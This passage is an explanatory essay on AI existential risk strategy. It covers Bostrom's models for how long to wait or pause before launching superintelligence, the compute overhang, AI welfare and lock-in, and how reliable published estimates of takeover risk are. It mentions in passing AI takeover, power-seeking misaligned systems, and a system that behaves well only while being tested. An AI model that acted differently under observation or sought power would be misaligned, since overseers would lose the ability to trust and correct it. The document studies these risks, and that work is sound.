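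Slowing down is roughly neutral for fairness, because it does not change who owns the technology. It does give countries more time to agree to share the gains, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a deal is possible while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China, for instance, should each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the resources after superintelligence to a 20 percent chance of all of them, because a fifth would buy most of what a country wants. A country that has already won has no reason to share, so extra time helps only if governments are negotiating while the outcome is still uncertain. Meanwhile, the poor and the sick would bear much of the harm from delayed benefits.

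MacAskill and Moorhouse also think rising incomes make societies more careful, as in Jones's model. If people got rich from weaker AI before developers took the most dangerous steps, societies could make better decisions about those steps.

### Mistreatment of AI systems

Nobody knows what makes a system conscious, so companies may create vast numbers of AI systems without knowing whether they can suffer. Asking the systems will not settle the question. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build companions and assistants that act as if they had feelings, because customers want them. They also expect companies to train systems to deny being sentient or to say they like serving people, because that is convenient for the systems' owners. They compare this second practice to the breeding of broiler chickens, which now grow about four times as fast as in the 1950s.

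The number of digital beings could be enormous. MacAskill expects them to make up nearly all future beings, since they could copy themselves quickly and live where humans can't. Giving AI systems full political rights could also go badly. If every copy had a vote, the systems that copied themselves most would soon decide every election. Giving AI systems more freedom might make an AI takeover easier, or it might make one less likely by letting them pursue their goals openly.

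A slower path helps if researchers use the time to study AI welfare and legislators act on the results. Otherwise it may do little, because a halt to training stronger models does not limit how many copies of existing models companies run. Companies could also become so used to owning AI systems that they resist any later change. MacAskill suggests that giving AI systems rights could slow development, for example by requiring companies to pay for AI labour, but a country that was the only one to grant them would be at a disadvantage.

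### Can anyone steer the quality of the future?

MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his argument concerns tractability, or how much difference people can make. Laws and institutions rarely last more than a few centuries, while extinction is permanent, so preventing extinction might be the only reliable way to affect the distant future. One contributor to *Discussion Thread*, a forum debate about whether to prioritise survival or quality, said they voted as they did mainly because they took a "dim view" of efforts to improve futures in which humanity survives.

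MacAskill replies that a turbulent past does not imply a turbulent future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but eventually settles in one slot. He says that actions taken now matter in the long run only if their effects depend on what people choose, last for a very long time, and predictably make the future better or worse. The lock-in technologies make the first two conditions plausible. The third is much harder to satisfy. One can be fairly confident that preventing a coup would improve the future, but hardly anyone knows which way of allocating distant galaxies would be best. MacAskill expects many of his proposals to turn out misguided or even harmful.

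Another objection is that people should concentrate on aligning superintelligence and let it solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree in some cases. For instance, people have less reason to search for drugs themselves if AI will soon do it far better. But a coup could come before the AI that might have prevented it, and bargains that depend on not knowing who will win have to be made before someone does. New institutions and new leaders also take years to put in place.

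Someone who accepts that quality matters can still put survival first, because survivors can correct other mistakes later. This is a good reason to give survival extra weight, but it assumes that the survivors remain free to choose. People living under a permanent dictatorship could not correct its mistakes. The argument therefore supports paths that preserve both human life and the ability to change course, and counts against reducing extinction risk by means that nobody could later undo.

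### Postponing irreversible decisions

Some decisions can wait without much loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for a time, or without widespread approval. Without such an agreement, the first settlers could keep whatever they reached, because star systems might be easy to defend. Waiting would let people decide with the help of superintelligence. People alive today would lose almost nothing by waiting, since benefits such as a cure for cancer don't require resources from other galaxies.

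Decisions that cannot wait can be made temporary. MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions for AI should lapse unless people renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began this way, under interim agreements. Its members started negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. However, rivals may spend heavily to gain influence before each renewal deadline, and an expiry date does little good if the people in power also control the renewal.

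In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposed a more ambitious version of postponement. Humanity would first reduce the risk of existential catastrophe to a low and stable level, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, and only then do anything irreversible to bring that future about. He called the middle stage the *long reflection*. MacAskill mentions it as one form of "viatopia", his term for a state from which society can guide itself to a very good future without having decided in advance what that future is.

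A moratorium on superintelligence provides time while the danger remains, whereas a long reflection would begin after the danger had passed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that a pause of about five years might not be long enough, although it could reduce risk substantially. During a long reflection, people could enjoy most of the benefits of advanced AI. The main difficulty is political. Somebody would have to stop an impatient country or company from settling the stars or locking in its values early, and whoever had that much power could also dictate the result of the reflection.

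### Speeding up protective technology

In 2002, Bostrom proposed *differential technology development*, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It can reduce danger without delaying superintelligence, because the danger depends on the order in which technologies arrive.

Engineered pandemics are a good example. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid technological progress to make gene synthesis cheaper and reduce the skill needed to build a biological weapon. They recommend installing far-UVC lamps indoors, stockpiling advanced protective equipment and building systems to detect and track new pathogens. Far-UVC is short-wavelength ultraviolet light that inactivates airborne microbes but barely penetrates human skin. If these defences are in place before the weapons become easy to make, attacks will infect fewer people and may not be worth attempting. Similarly,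 MacAskill wants developers to build AI for fact-checking, forecasting and diplomacy sooner, so that it is ready when governments face the hardest decisions.

It is often hard to tell whether a technology is protective, because its effect depends on who has it and what their rivals expect, as well as on what it does. A country with an effective missile defence could launch a nuclear first strike without fearing retaliation, and a rival that saw the defence coming might attack before it was finished. Surveillance can expose a terrorist building a biological weapon, but it can also help a dictator find dissidents. Even far-UVC lamps could make a government more willing to use a pathogen if only its own population had them.

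Alignment research has the same problem. AI that reliably obeyed its operators would be much less likely to take over, but it would also give a would-be dictator a loyal army. MacAskill suggests requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and testing them to check that they do. Such rules would make alignment more clearly protective, as long as the people restrained by the rules could not rewrite them.

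## How long to wait, and at which stage

Waiting before launching superintelligence gives researchers time to make it safer, but people die of ordinary causes during the wait, and a war or a pandemic could end civilisation first. The best delay depends on how quickly research lowers the risk and on which of these losses one counts. Given the same risk and rate of progress, someone who counts only the lives of existing people might wait seven years, while someone trying to maximise humanity's chance of survival might wait 21.

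### The best launch date for people now alive

The go/no-go model that produced the 97 percent threshold allowed only an immediate launch or none. Bostrom extends it by letting people choose to launch *t* years from now. As before, the yearly chance of dying is *m0* = 1/40 until a successful launch and *m1* = 1/1,400 afterwards, and a failed launch kills everyone at once.

The chance of failure is *p0* if the launch happens today, and it falls by a constant fraction *g* each year as safety research advances. The continuous rate of decline is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so the risk at time *t* is

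P(t) = p0 · e^(−rt).

People now alive can then expect to live, on average, for another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt))/m1

years. The part before the plus sign counts the years they live before the launch. The rest is their chance of living until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years they would then have.

To find the best date, imagine postponing the launch by a very short time *dt*. Safety research raises the chance of success by *r*·*P*·*dt*, and success is worth 1/*m1* years. Everyone also lives for *dt* more years of ordinary life. On the other side, each person has a chance *m0*·*dt* of dying before the launch, and so of losing the (1 − *P*)/*m1* years they could have expected from it. Postponing is worthwhile as long as

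r·P/m1 + 1 > m0·(1 − P)/m1.

The best moment to launch comes when the two sides are equal. Multiplying by *m1* and solving for *P* gives the risk at that moment:

P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

The wait is the time that the risk takes to fall from *p0* to *P**, which is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0·(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)].

If *t** comes out negative, the risk is already below *P** and waiting does not pay.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk and research lowers the risk by 20 percent a year, which makes *r* about 0.223. Then *P** is 0.0243/0.248, or 9.8 percent, and the risk takes about 7.3 years to fall to that level. The table compares this launch date with an earlier and a later one.

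| Launch date | Chance of living to see it | Risk at launch | Chance of reaching the longer life | Average remaining life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100% | 50% | 50% | 700 years |
| In 7.3 years | 83% | 9.8% | 75% | 1,059 years |
| In 20 years | 61% | 0.6% | 60% | 860 years |

Twenty years of research would make the launch very safe, but in this model almost four in ten people would have died by then.

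### The risk at which to launch

The starting risk *p0* does not appear in the formula for *P**, so if waiting is worthwhile at all, the launch should happen at the same level of risk whether today's risk is 20 percent or 95 percent. In the example, someone who thinks today's risk is 20 percent should wait 3.2 years and someone who thinks it is 80 percent should wait 9.4 years, but both should launch when the risk has fallen to 9.8 percent. Each doubling of the starting risk adds 3.1 years, the time research takes to halve the risk.

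This makes disagreement about today's risk less damaging than it seems. Two governments that put the risk at 40 and 80 percent would want launch dates only about three years apart if they agreed on the rate of progress. But nobody has a way to tell when the risk has fallen to 9.8 percent, which both governments would need to know.

One reader of Bostrom's paper worried that the rule would never lead to a launch, because people alive next year will also have about 40 years left and a fresh calculation might give the same wait again. But if the research goes as planned, a year of progress lowers the risk to 40 percent, and the formula then gives a wait of 6.3 years instead of 7.3. Bostrom describes a more realistic way for a delay to go on forever, in which the people who control the launch are always too young and healthy to be in a hurry, and each new group of them may have its own reasons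 to put it off.

The rule has the uncomfortable consequence of allowing more risk when research slows. As *r* falls, *P** rises, and with no progress at all it reaches the 97 percent of the go/no-go model. If research stalled while the risk was still 50 percent, someone following the rule would launch at once, because more people would die during further waiting without reducing the risk. A person who cares about later generations would more likely look for another approach to safety.

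### The best launch date for humanity's survival

Bostrom cites an earlier, simpler model by Damon Binder (2021) that leaves out individual deaths. It weighs the one-time danger of launching superintelligence against the background danger of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics. An aligned superintelligence would end the background danger, so a long delay is also risky.

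Let λ (lambda) be the background chance of extinction per year. Humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is

S(t) = e^(−λt) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt)).

A short delay adds *r*·*P*·*dt* to the chance of a successful launch and costs λ·(1 − *P*)·*dt*. These are equal when

P* = λ/(λ + r), which gives t* = (1/r) · ln[p0·(λ + r)/λ].

The two models can be compared by applying both to the same case. This calculation is new, not one that Bostrom or Binder published, and it assumes a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year. If the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 20 percent a year, the best wait is about 21 years and the risk at launch is 0.45 percent. Humanity's overall chance of survival is then 97 percent, compared with 90 percent if the launch happens after 7.3 years.

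Bostrom's formula and the survival formula differ only in how they count the harm of waiting. Bostrom's counts the 2.5 percent of existing people who lose their chance of a longer life with each year's delay, while the survival formula counts only the 0.1 percent that the year adds to the danger of extinction. The gap between their results is very large when safety research is slow. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives an immediate launch and the survival formula gives a wait of 170 years.

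Even so, 170 years is much shorter than the ten-million-year delays that *Astronomical Waste* seemed to justify. Its argument included the galaxies people would lose by starting late but not the chance that they would die out during the delay. When that risk is included, there is a limit to how long even someone who cares mainly about the distant future should wait. The limit depends only weakly on the size of the background hazard. In the example, dividing the hazard by ten adds about ten years to the wait, and multiplying it by ten takes about ten years off.

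A government would probably use a higher hazard than humanity as a whole should, because it counts its own destruction as well as everyone's. If it thinks it has a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed by a rival, it should wait 11 years and launch at a risk of 4.3 percent. Publishing a safety technique that cut the risk from 8 to 4 percent could then backfire, because this government would launch when humanity would be better off if it kept waiting.

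The survival formula also assumes that the background hazard never falls unless superintelligence removes it. Without superintelligence, extinction is then eventually certain, so this assumption alone makes any launch, however risky, better than a permanent ban. If people could make nuclear war and pandemics less likely by other means, they could reasonably wait longer, perhaps indefinitely.

### Why fast and slow research both shorten the wait

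The table gives some of the waits that Bostrom calculates for existing people. The columns show the risk of a launch today.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
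| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The published version mistakenly has 14.3 years where this table has 31.4. A reader found this by rerunning the calculation, and the formula does give 31.4.

Long waits are best when research progresses at a moderate speed. Very fast research soon makes the risk too small to justify waiting longer. If research is very slow, a year of waiting barely reduces the risk, and 2.5 percent of people die during that year. With a starting risk of 50 percent, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk falls by more than about 2.3 percent a year. The best wait is longest, at 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 7.5 percent a year.

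Much of the case for an early launch therefore depends on counting ordinary deaths. In the survival model, with the same starting risk and a background hazard of 0.1 percent, an immediate launch is best only if research lowers the risk by less than 0.1 percent a year. If research lowers it by between 0.1 and 2.3 percent a year, the person-affecting view favours launching now despite even odds of extinction, while someone maximising humanity's survival should wait, for a century or more in most of that range.

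### Discounting, quality of life and caution

Bostrom then changes how people value the years they stand to gain. If they discount the future at a rate ρ (rho), the risk at which to launch becomes

P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r).

Discounting lengthens the wait because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that success would bring much more than the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would take away. The effect is small in the worked example but can be very large when research is slow. With a 50 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, a 3 percent discount rate changes the answer from launching now to waiting 29 years. If the risk falls by 0.1 percent a year, the wait becomes 142 years.

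A better life after the launch pulls in the other direction, since every year of delay then also costs people a year of that better life. But this effect has a ceiling. However good life after superintelligence might be, the risk at launch should never be higher than

(m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r),

which is 19.8 percent in the example with 3 percent discounting. Even the prospect of paradise does not justify launching at 50 percent when a little more than four years of research would bring the risk below 20, because the delay makes people more likely to reach paradise at all.

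A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how good life is after the launch. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If life after the launch is no better than life now, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

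Finally, people may care less about each additional year the more years they already have. Bostrom gives a life of *x* discounted, quality-adjusted years the value

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ),

and sets γ at 0.26, a typical figure from studies in health economics. (This γ applies to years of life, whereas the one in Jones's model applied to consumption.) People with such preferences are less willing to stake the years they have on a chance of many more, so they wait longer.

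The next table applies each change to the worked example, in which the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 20 percent a year. The last row repeats the survival calculation.

| What counts | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life, no discounting | 7.3 years | 9.8% |
| 3% discounting | 7.8 years | 8.7% |
| 3% discounting, life afterwards twice as good | 5.6 years | 14% |
| 3% discounting, life afterwards ten times as good | 4.4 years | 19% |
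| 3% discounting, twice as good, extra years worth less | 6.5 years | 12% |
| Humanity's survival, 0.1% background hazard | 21 years | 0.45% |

All the person-affecting variants give a wait of between four and eight years. At this rate of safety progress, the length of the wait depends far more on whether one prioritizes existing people or humanity's survival than on any of the refinements.

### When to pause

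So far, safety research has advanced at a constant rate and the launch could happen at any time. In reality nobody can launch superintelligence today, and research may go faster at some stages of development than at others. Bostrom therefore divides the wait in two. Phase 1 lasts until a system exists that developers could deploy. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that moment and the launch. (He calls the system AGI, for artificial general intelligence, and does not distinguish it sharply from superintelligence.)

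During Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems, and they do not know how the final one will work. He assumes moderate progress of 5 or 10 percent a year. Once the final system exists, researchers can run it in a restricted environment, look for ways it fails, build oversight into it and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects a burst of progress that fades as researchers solve the easier problems. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

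Each stage *k* has its own rate *r_k*. If Δ*t_k* is the time spent in that stage so far, the risk is

p(t) = p0 · e^(−R(t)), where R(t) = Σ r_k·Δt_k.

With these figures, the first 3.6 months of the pause remove 30 percent of the remaining risk, and the first 15.6 months remove almost half. A year's pause at the start of Phase 2 lowers the risk by 43 percent, compared with 5 or 10 percent for an extra year in Phase 1. If people can delay by only one year, they should use that year after the system exists.

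Bostrom works out the best pause in eight scenarios, four of which are shown in the table. He assumes that life after the launch is twice as good, that people discount at 3 percent, and that they have the cautious preferences described above. The percentages at the top of the table are the risk of a launch today, before any progress in Phase 1.

| Time until the system exists | Yearly fall in risk until then | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
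|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It exists now | – | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 10% | 1.5 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.5 years |
| 10 years | 5% | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | 10% | No pause | No pause | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |

The same three answers, 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, recur because they are the points at which Bostrom chose to end one stage and begin a slower one. The model is good evidence that a pause should last as long as research is unusually productive, but it can't show whether that will be four months or four years.

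A short pause can also leave a high risk. If the system exists now and carries a 95 percent risk, the model's best pause is 6.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 38 percent. By then the risk is falling by only 2 percent a year, so waiting longer would do existing people more harm than good.

Bostrom also considers the case where people can shorten Phase 1. In many cases the best plan is to build the system as soon as possible and use some of the time saved for a pause. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doubts that anyone can change the length of Phase 1 much, since it depends on technical difficulty and competition between investors, while the pause may be a deliberate choice by a few company leaders or officials.

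The two halves of the slogan do not have equally strong support. In one scenario, the system would normally take 20 years to build, and a launch today would carry a 50 percent risk of extinction. On the normal schedule, developers pause for 3.6 months and launch after 20.3 years, at a risk of about 4 percent. If they can build the system at once, the best plan for people alive today is to do so, pause for about four years and launch at a risk of about 19 percent. The faster plan gives these people a 73 percent chance of reaching the longer life, compared with 58 percent on the normal schedule, because far fewer of them die while waiting. But it also makes extinction at launch more than four times as likely.

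Someone trying to maximise humanity's survival would choose differently. Building the system early brings the burst of research forward but does not make it larger, and it gives up years of steady progress beforehand. With a background hazard of 0.1 percent, that person would take the full 20 years of Phase 1, pause for another 6.3 years and launch at a risk of about 1.9 percent. A pause at the end is therefore good on both moral views, while hurrying towards it mainly benefits people who would otherwise die first. Bostrom originally meant to analyse timing from the impersonal view as well, but left it for later work.

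### The assumptions behind the short waits

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, which can change a good deal depending on some of his assumptions. One assumption is that the launch happens on a single date. He acknowledges that real deployment would probably be gradual, but he expects the same trade-offs to apply. Gradual deployment could be safer if early, limited uses revealed problems that developers could still fix. It could also make the pause less complete, because a company that uses its new system for safety research has already begun to rely on it, and a misaligned system could do harm from inside the company. The model excludes any danger from the new system during the months of experiments before launch.

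No one has measured the burst of safety progress either. Its rates are illustrative, and there are reasons to expect slower progress. A capable system might behave well only while researchers are testing it, and they would have to check any safety work it did for them. Anthropic's experiment with Claude agents gives only limited support to the idea that AI can speed up such work.

Without a burst, the best pause could be longer or disappear. Suppose the system exists now with a 50 percent risk, life afterwards is twice as good and people discount at 3 percent. If the risk falls by a steady 5 percent a year, the best wait is 5.7 years instead of 1.3. If it falls by 2 percent a year, existing people should not wait at all. A plan to hurry now and pause later therefore depends on the burst. If the burst doesn't come, developers will have given up years of preparation and will have a system they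 don't know how to make safe. Bostrom partly addresses this in a further model, in which the launch date depends on the results of safety tests.

The model's treatment of ordinary deaths also pushes the answer towards an early launch. An average of 40 remaining years fits today's population, but a constant yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, puts far too many deaths in the near future, because most people are young enough that their risk of dying stays low for decades. About 170,000 people die each day, which is roughly 0.76 percent of the world's population a year, less than a third of the model's rate. Using 0.76 percent in the worked example raises the wait from 7.3 to 12.6 years and lowers the risk at launch from 9.8 to 3 percent. The right wait is somewhat less than 12.6 years, since the death rate of people now alive rises as they age, but it is well above 7.3.

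Better medicine would lengthen the wait further. If doctors could cut the yearly chance of dying from 1/40 to 1/400 without superintelligence, the wait in the same example would be 18.6 years. Bostrom notes that even before the treatment arrived, people who were confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years could wait 50 years for superintelligence at about the same risk of dying as a wait of less than ten years carries today. He also calculates that, with no Phase 1, an initial risk of 80 percent and 3 percent discounting, the best pause grows from 6.3 to 18 years if the death rate drops to 1/1,400 as soon as the system exists. With 1.5 percent discounting, it grows to almost 34 years.

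Critics object that Bostrom models safety research in great detail but never estimates the probability of a breakthrough in longevity medicine. His main tables in effect set it to zero. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait acceptable, but that it has been slow so far. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late. This is a fair point about timing, but it also means that a breakthrough should become more likely as AI improves, which makes leaving it out harder to justify.

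The world may also become more dangerous during the wait. Bostrom thinks this is more likely than a sudden medical breakthrough, because systems just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons, run swarms of autonomous drones or provoke a major war, while new drugs have to go through years of clinical trials. This danger is a state hazard, a risk that continues for as long as the pause does. When he doubles the death rate to 1/20 during the pause, the best pause for an existing system with an 80 percent risk drops from 6.3 to 2.6 years.

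An extra hazard has an even larger effect on the survival calculation, where waiting had added little risk. If near-superintelligent systems add a 1 percent yearly chance of extinction to the background 0.1 percent, the best wait in the worked example falls from 21 to 10.6 years, and the risk at launch rises from 0.45 to 4.7 percent. For someone who cares about humanity's survival, a long pause makes sense only if people can keep the existing systems under control throughout.

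These objections do not all favor the same change to the waiting time, but people can wait longer and lose little life expectancy, because it changes slowly near the best launch date. One of Bostrom's readers asked how long people could wait if they gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years, and people can still expect to live another 1,008 years. In the worked example, the same sacrifice extends the wait from 7.3 to about 15 years and cuts the risk at launch from 9.8 to 1.7 percent. A fairly selfish person with only a modest concern for the future should therefore wait about twice as long as the pure person-affecting formula implies.

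### Computing power that builds up during a pause

A common objection to pausing is that it would create a *compute overhang*, a stock of unused computing power that developers could have used for stronger models. Suppose the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year, and governments forbid new frontier models for two years while chip factories keep working. When the pause ends, developers can use 16 times as much computing power as before in a single step. Better algorithms could build up in the same way. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. He points out that the world would also miss the chance to learn from weaker systems and get used to them. In his extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody can control who builds it.

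The objection depends on hazard growing faster than the size of the step, which is plausible because developers cannot learn from the systems they skip. If hazard grew only in proportion to size, one big jump would carry the same total hazard as four steps a quarter as large, and the overhang would do no harm by itself. If hazard instead rises with the square of the step's size, four steps with a hazard of 0.02 each add up to 0.08, while a single jump of the same total length has a hazard of 0.32. The chance of catastrophe rises from 8 to 27 percent. To offset this, safety research during the pause would have to cut the hazard by three-quarters, which would take more than six years at a reduction of 20 percent a year.

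One of Bostrom's critics replies that a successful pause would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms, and would end only when there was a consensus that it was safe to continue. An overhang would then be a sign that the pause had failed. This answers the objection in principle, but such a pause would be much harder to enforce. A better algorithm may come from a few researchers with modest equipment, whose work is harder for governments to detect than a large chip factory.

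A less demanding reply is that governments could end the pause gradually. If they limited how much each new training run could exceed the last, developers could not use the overhang to skip steps. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they could not use them to train new models, so the stock might grow more slowly than the objection assumes. Both replies need rules that hold during the pause and after it, when developers will be most eager to catch up.

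The overhang is a much greater problem for a long, early pause than for a short, late one. If available computing power grows fourfold a year, it increases by only about half during a 3.6-month pause but a thousandfold during a five-year pause.

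## How well the risk can be estimated

Published estimates of the risk from superintelligence range from less than 1 percent to near-certainty. They are all judgments, and not all about the same question, so they would still differ somewhat even if everyone agreed about the technology. Researchers can roughly measure how fast AI systems are improving, but nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk, which matters just as much for choosing a path.

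### What the published estimates refer to

Four of the best-known estimates come from different kinds of work. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Another estimate comes from Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong results in forecasting competitions. The AI Futures Project gave its figure as a worked example in a proposal for pacing AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for theirs in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

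| Source | Date and sample | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023; part of a sample of 2,778 researchers | Will future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% (median) |
| Grace and colleagues | Same survey, another part of the sample | Will human inability to control advanced AI cause the same outcome? | 10% (median) |
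| Samotsvety | September 2022; a few members | Will misaligned AI take over by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first? | 25% |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026; the group's own judgment | Will humans irreversibly lose control during a full-speed takeoff of about 18 months? | 75% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | September 2025; two authors | Will everyone die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's? | Nearly 100% |

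The estimates cover different outcomes, from loss of control to extinction, and different periods. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent covers only the months of takeoff, and applies only if developers go at full speed. As Gan describes it, that takeoff begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Samotsvety's 25 percent covers most of a century and any speed of development. It is also four years old and predates ChatGPT.

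The survey's answers give reason for caution about all such numbers. The median answer was 10 percent for a catastrophe caused by a failure to control AI and 5 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI in general, but the first cannot be more likely because it is included in the second. Naming a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine. Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. On the broader question, the average answer was about 16 percent because a minority gave very high figures. Skill at building AI systems also does not imply skill at forecasting their effects on the world.

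### Risk on each path

A person choosing between paths needs to know the risk on each of them, but most of the published figures are averages over whatever path the forecaster expects. If *P(i)* is the chance that the world takes path *i*, the overall risk is

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(i) · P(catastrophe | i).

Two forecasters can give a survey the same estimate of overall risk and still disagree about whether slowing down would reduce it. Suppose both put the overall risk at 25 percent and think fast and slow development equally likely. One believes the fast path carries a 40 percent risk and the slow path 10 percent, and so has a strong reason to slow down. The other believes both paths carry a 25 percent risk, and so has no reason to.

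This also means that estimates that seem to conflict may be compatible. In Gan's model, the risk of losing control is 8 percent on a slower path and 75 percent at full speed. Someone who accepted both figures and saw a one-in-four chance of full speed would put the overall risk at 0.25 × 75 + 0.75 × 8, or about 25 percent, the same as Samotsvety's figure. Yudkowsky and Soares also give a conditional estimate, so they could put the overall risk quite low if they expected governments to ban superintelligence in time.

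In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that policymakers have made little use of forecasts, partly because an official who learns that some event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a given action would change that chance. The researchers recommend asking how forecasts would differ under particular policies.

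Even conditional questions need careful wording. A forecaster asked "How likely is catastrophe if governments slow development?" may imagine the circumstances in which governments would do so. The slow path would look safer than it is if he assumes they slow down because they already cooperate well, and more dangerous if he assumes they do so only after a terrifying accident. An official deciding whether to slow down needs to know how likely catastrophe is if she does so in the world as it is now.

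### Forecasts of something that happens once

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events she considers 20 percent likely happen about a fifth of the time. Weather forecasters can check this within a year or so because they forecast rain every day. For a single event, the usual measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

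If the world went through a full-speed takeoff and kept control, a person who had put the risk at 5 percent would have a squared error of 0.05², or 0.0025, and a person who had put it at 75 percent would have one of 0.56. But the second person might still have been right about the danger, since a 75 percent risk leaves a one in four chance of a good result. An observer who had trusted the two equally should now favor the first by about four to one, which is weak evidence about anyone's judgment. Telling a true risk of 5 percent from one of 10 percent would take about a hundred comparable transitions, and even then chance could obscure the difference between an expected five catastrophes and an expected ten.

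Nobody could make even the single comparison in the most important cases. If everyone dies, nobody is left to score the forecast. If governments slow development because they believe the 75 percent estimate for full speed, that estimate is never tested. A warning that people act on can look like a false alarm, and there may be no way to find out whether it was one.

### Records on nearer questions

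One substitute is to check how well forecasters do on questions that resolve sooner. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on particular risks and others *superforecasters*, who have outstanding records on short-term questions. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert at 3 percent. Months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly narrowed the gap.

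Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since been resolved. On average, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. Two companies' systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert in a newer panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

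This is good evidence against forecasts that powerful AI is far away, but only indirect evidence about risk. A person can underestimate how quickly AI will win mathematics medals and still be right that people will keep control of it. But faster progress leaves less time for safety research, so anyone whose low estimate of risk assumed slow progress has a reason to raise it.

Sarma and colleagues find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they take this as a meaningful signal. They define AGI mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better. The strength of the signal depends on how independent the methods are, but forecasters read one another's work and see the same new models come out.

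The gaps in forecasting methods that Sarma and colleagues list in their review are more useful here than the dates. Forecasts of AGI have not resolved, so nobody can check their calibration. Leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and some of the answers leak into training data. Few outsiders have tested the models that shape expectations. Forecasts also depend heavily on definitions. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for full automation of labor it was 2116. The wording of a question can move an answer by another 10 to 15 years. Even people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often disagree about both timing and risk. Three language models drafted most of the review by Sarma and colleagues, under the direction of human researchers who checked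 the facts, so its summaries of other studies deserve a little extra caution.

All of these problems are worse for estimates of risk. AGI's arrival would settle most disputes about its date, but if humanity survived, people would still disagree about how large the risk had been.

### Steps and scenarios

Another approach is to divide a catastrophe into steps and estimate each one. Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which considers a catastrophe by 2070. He asked whether people would be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically, whether they would have strong incentives to do so, and whether aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that people still wanted to use. Then he asked whether some of these systems would seek power in ways that did great damage, whether this would grow until nearly all of humanity had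 permanently lost power, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so they multiply:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent. Few people could say whether they think a step is 40 or 50 percent likely, yet adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps is enough to raise the total to 12 percent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8 percent.

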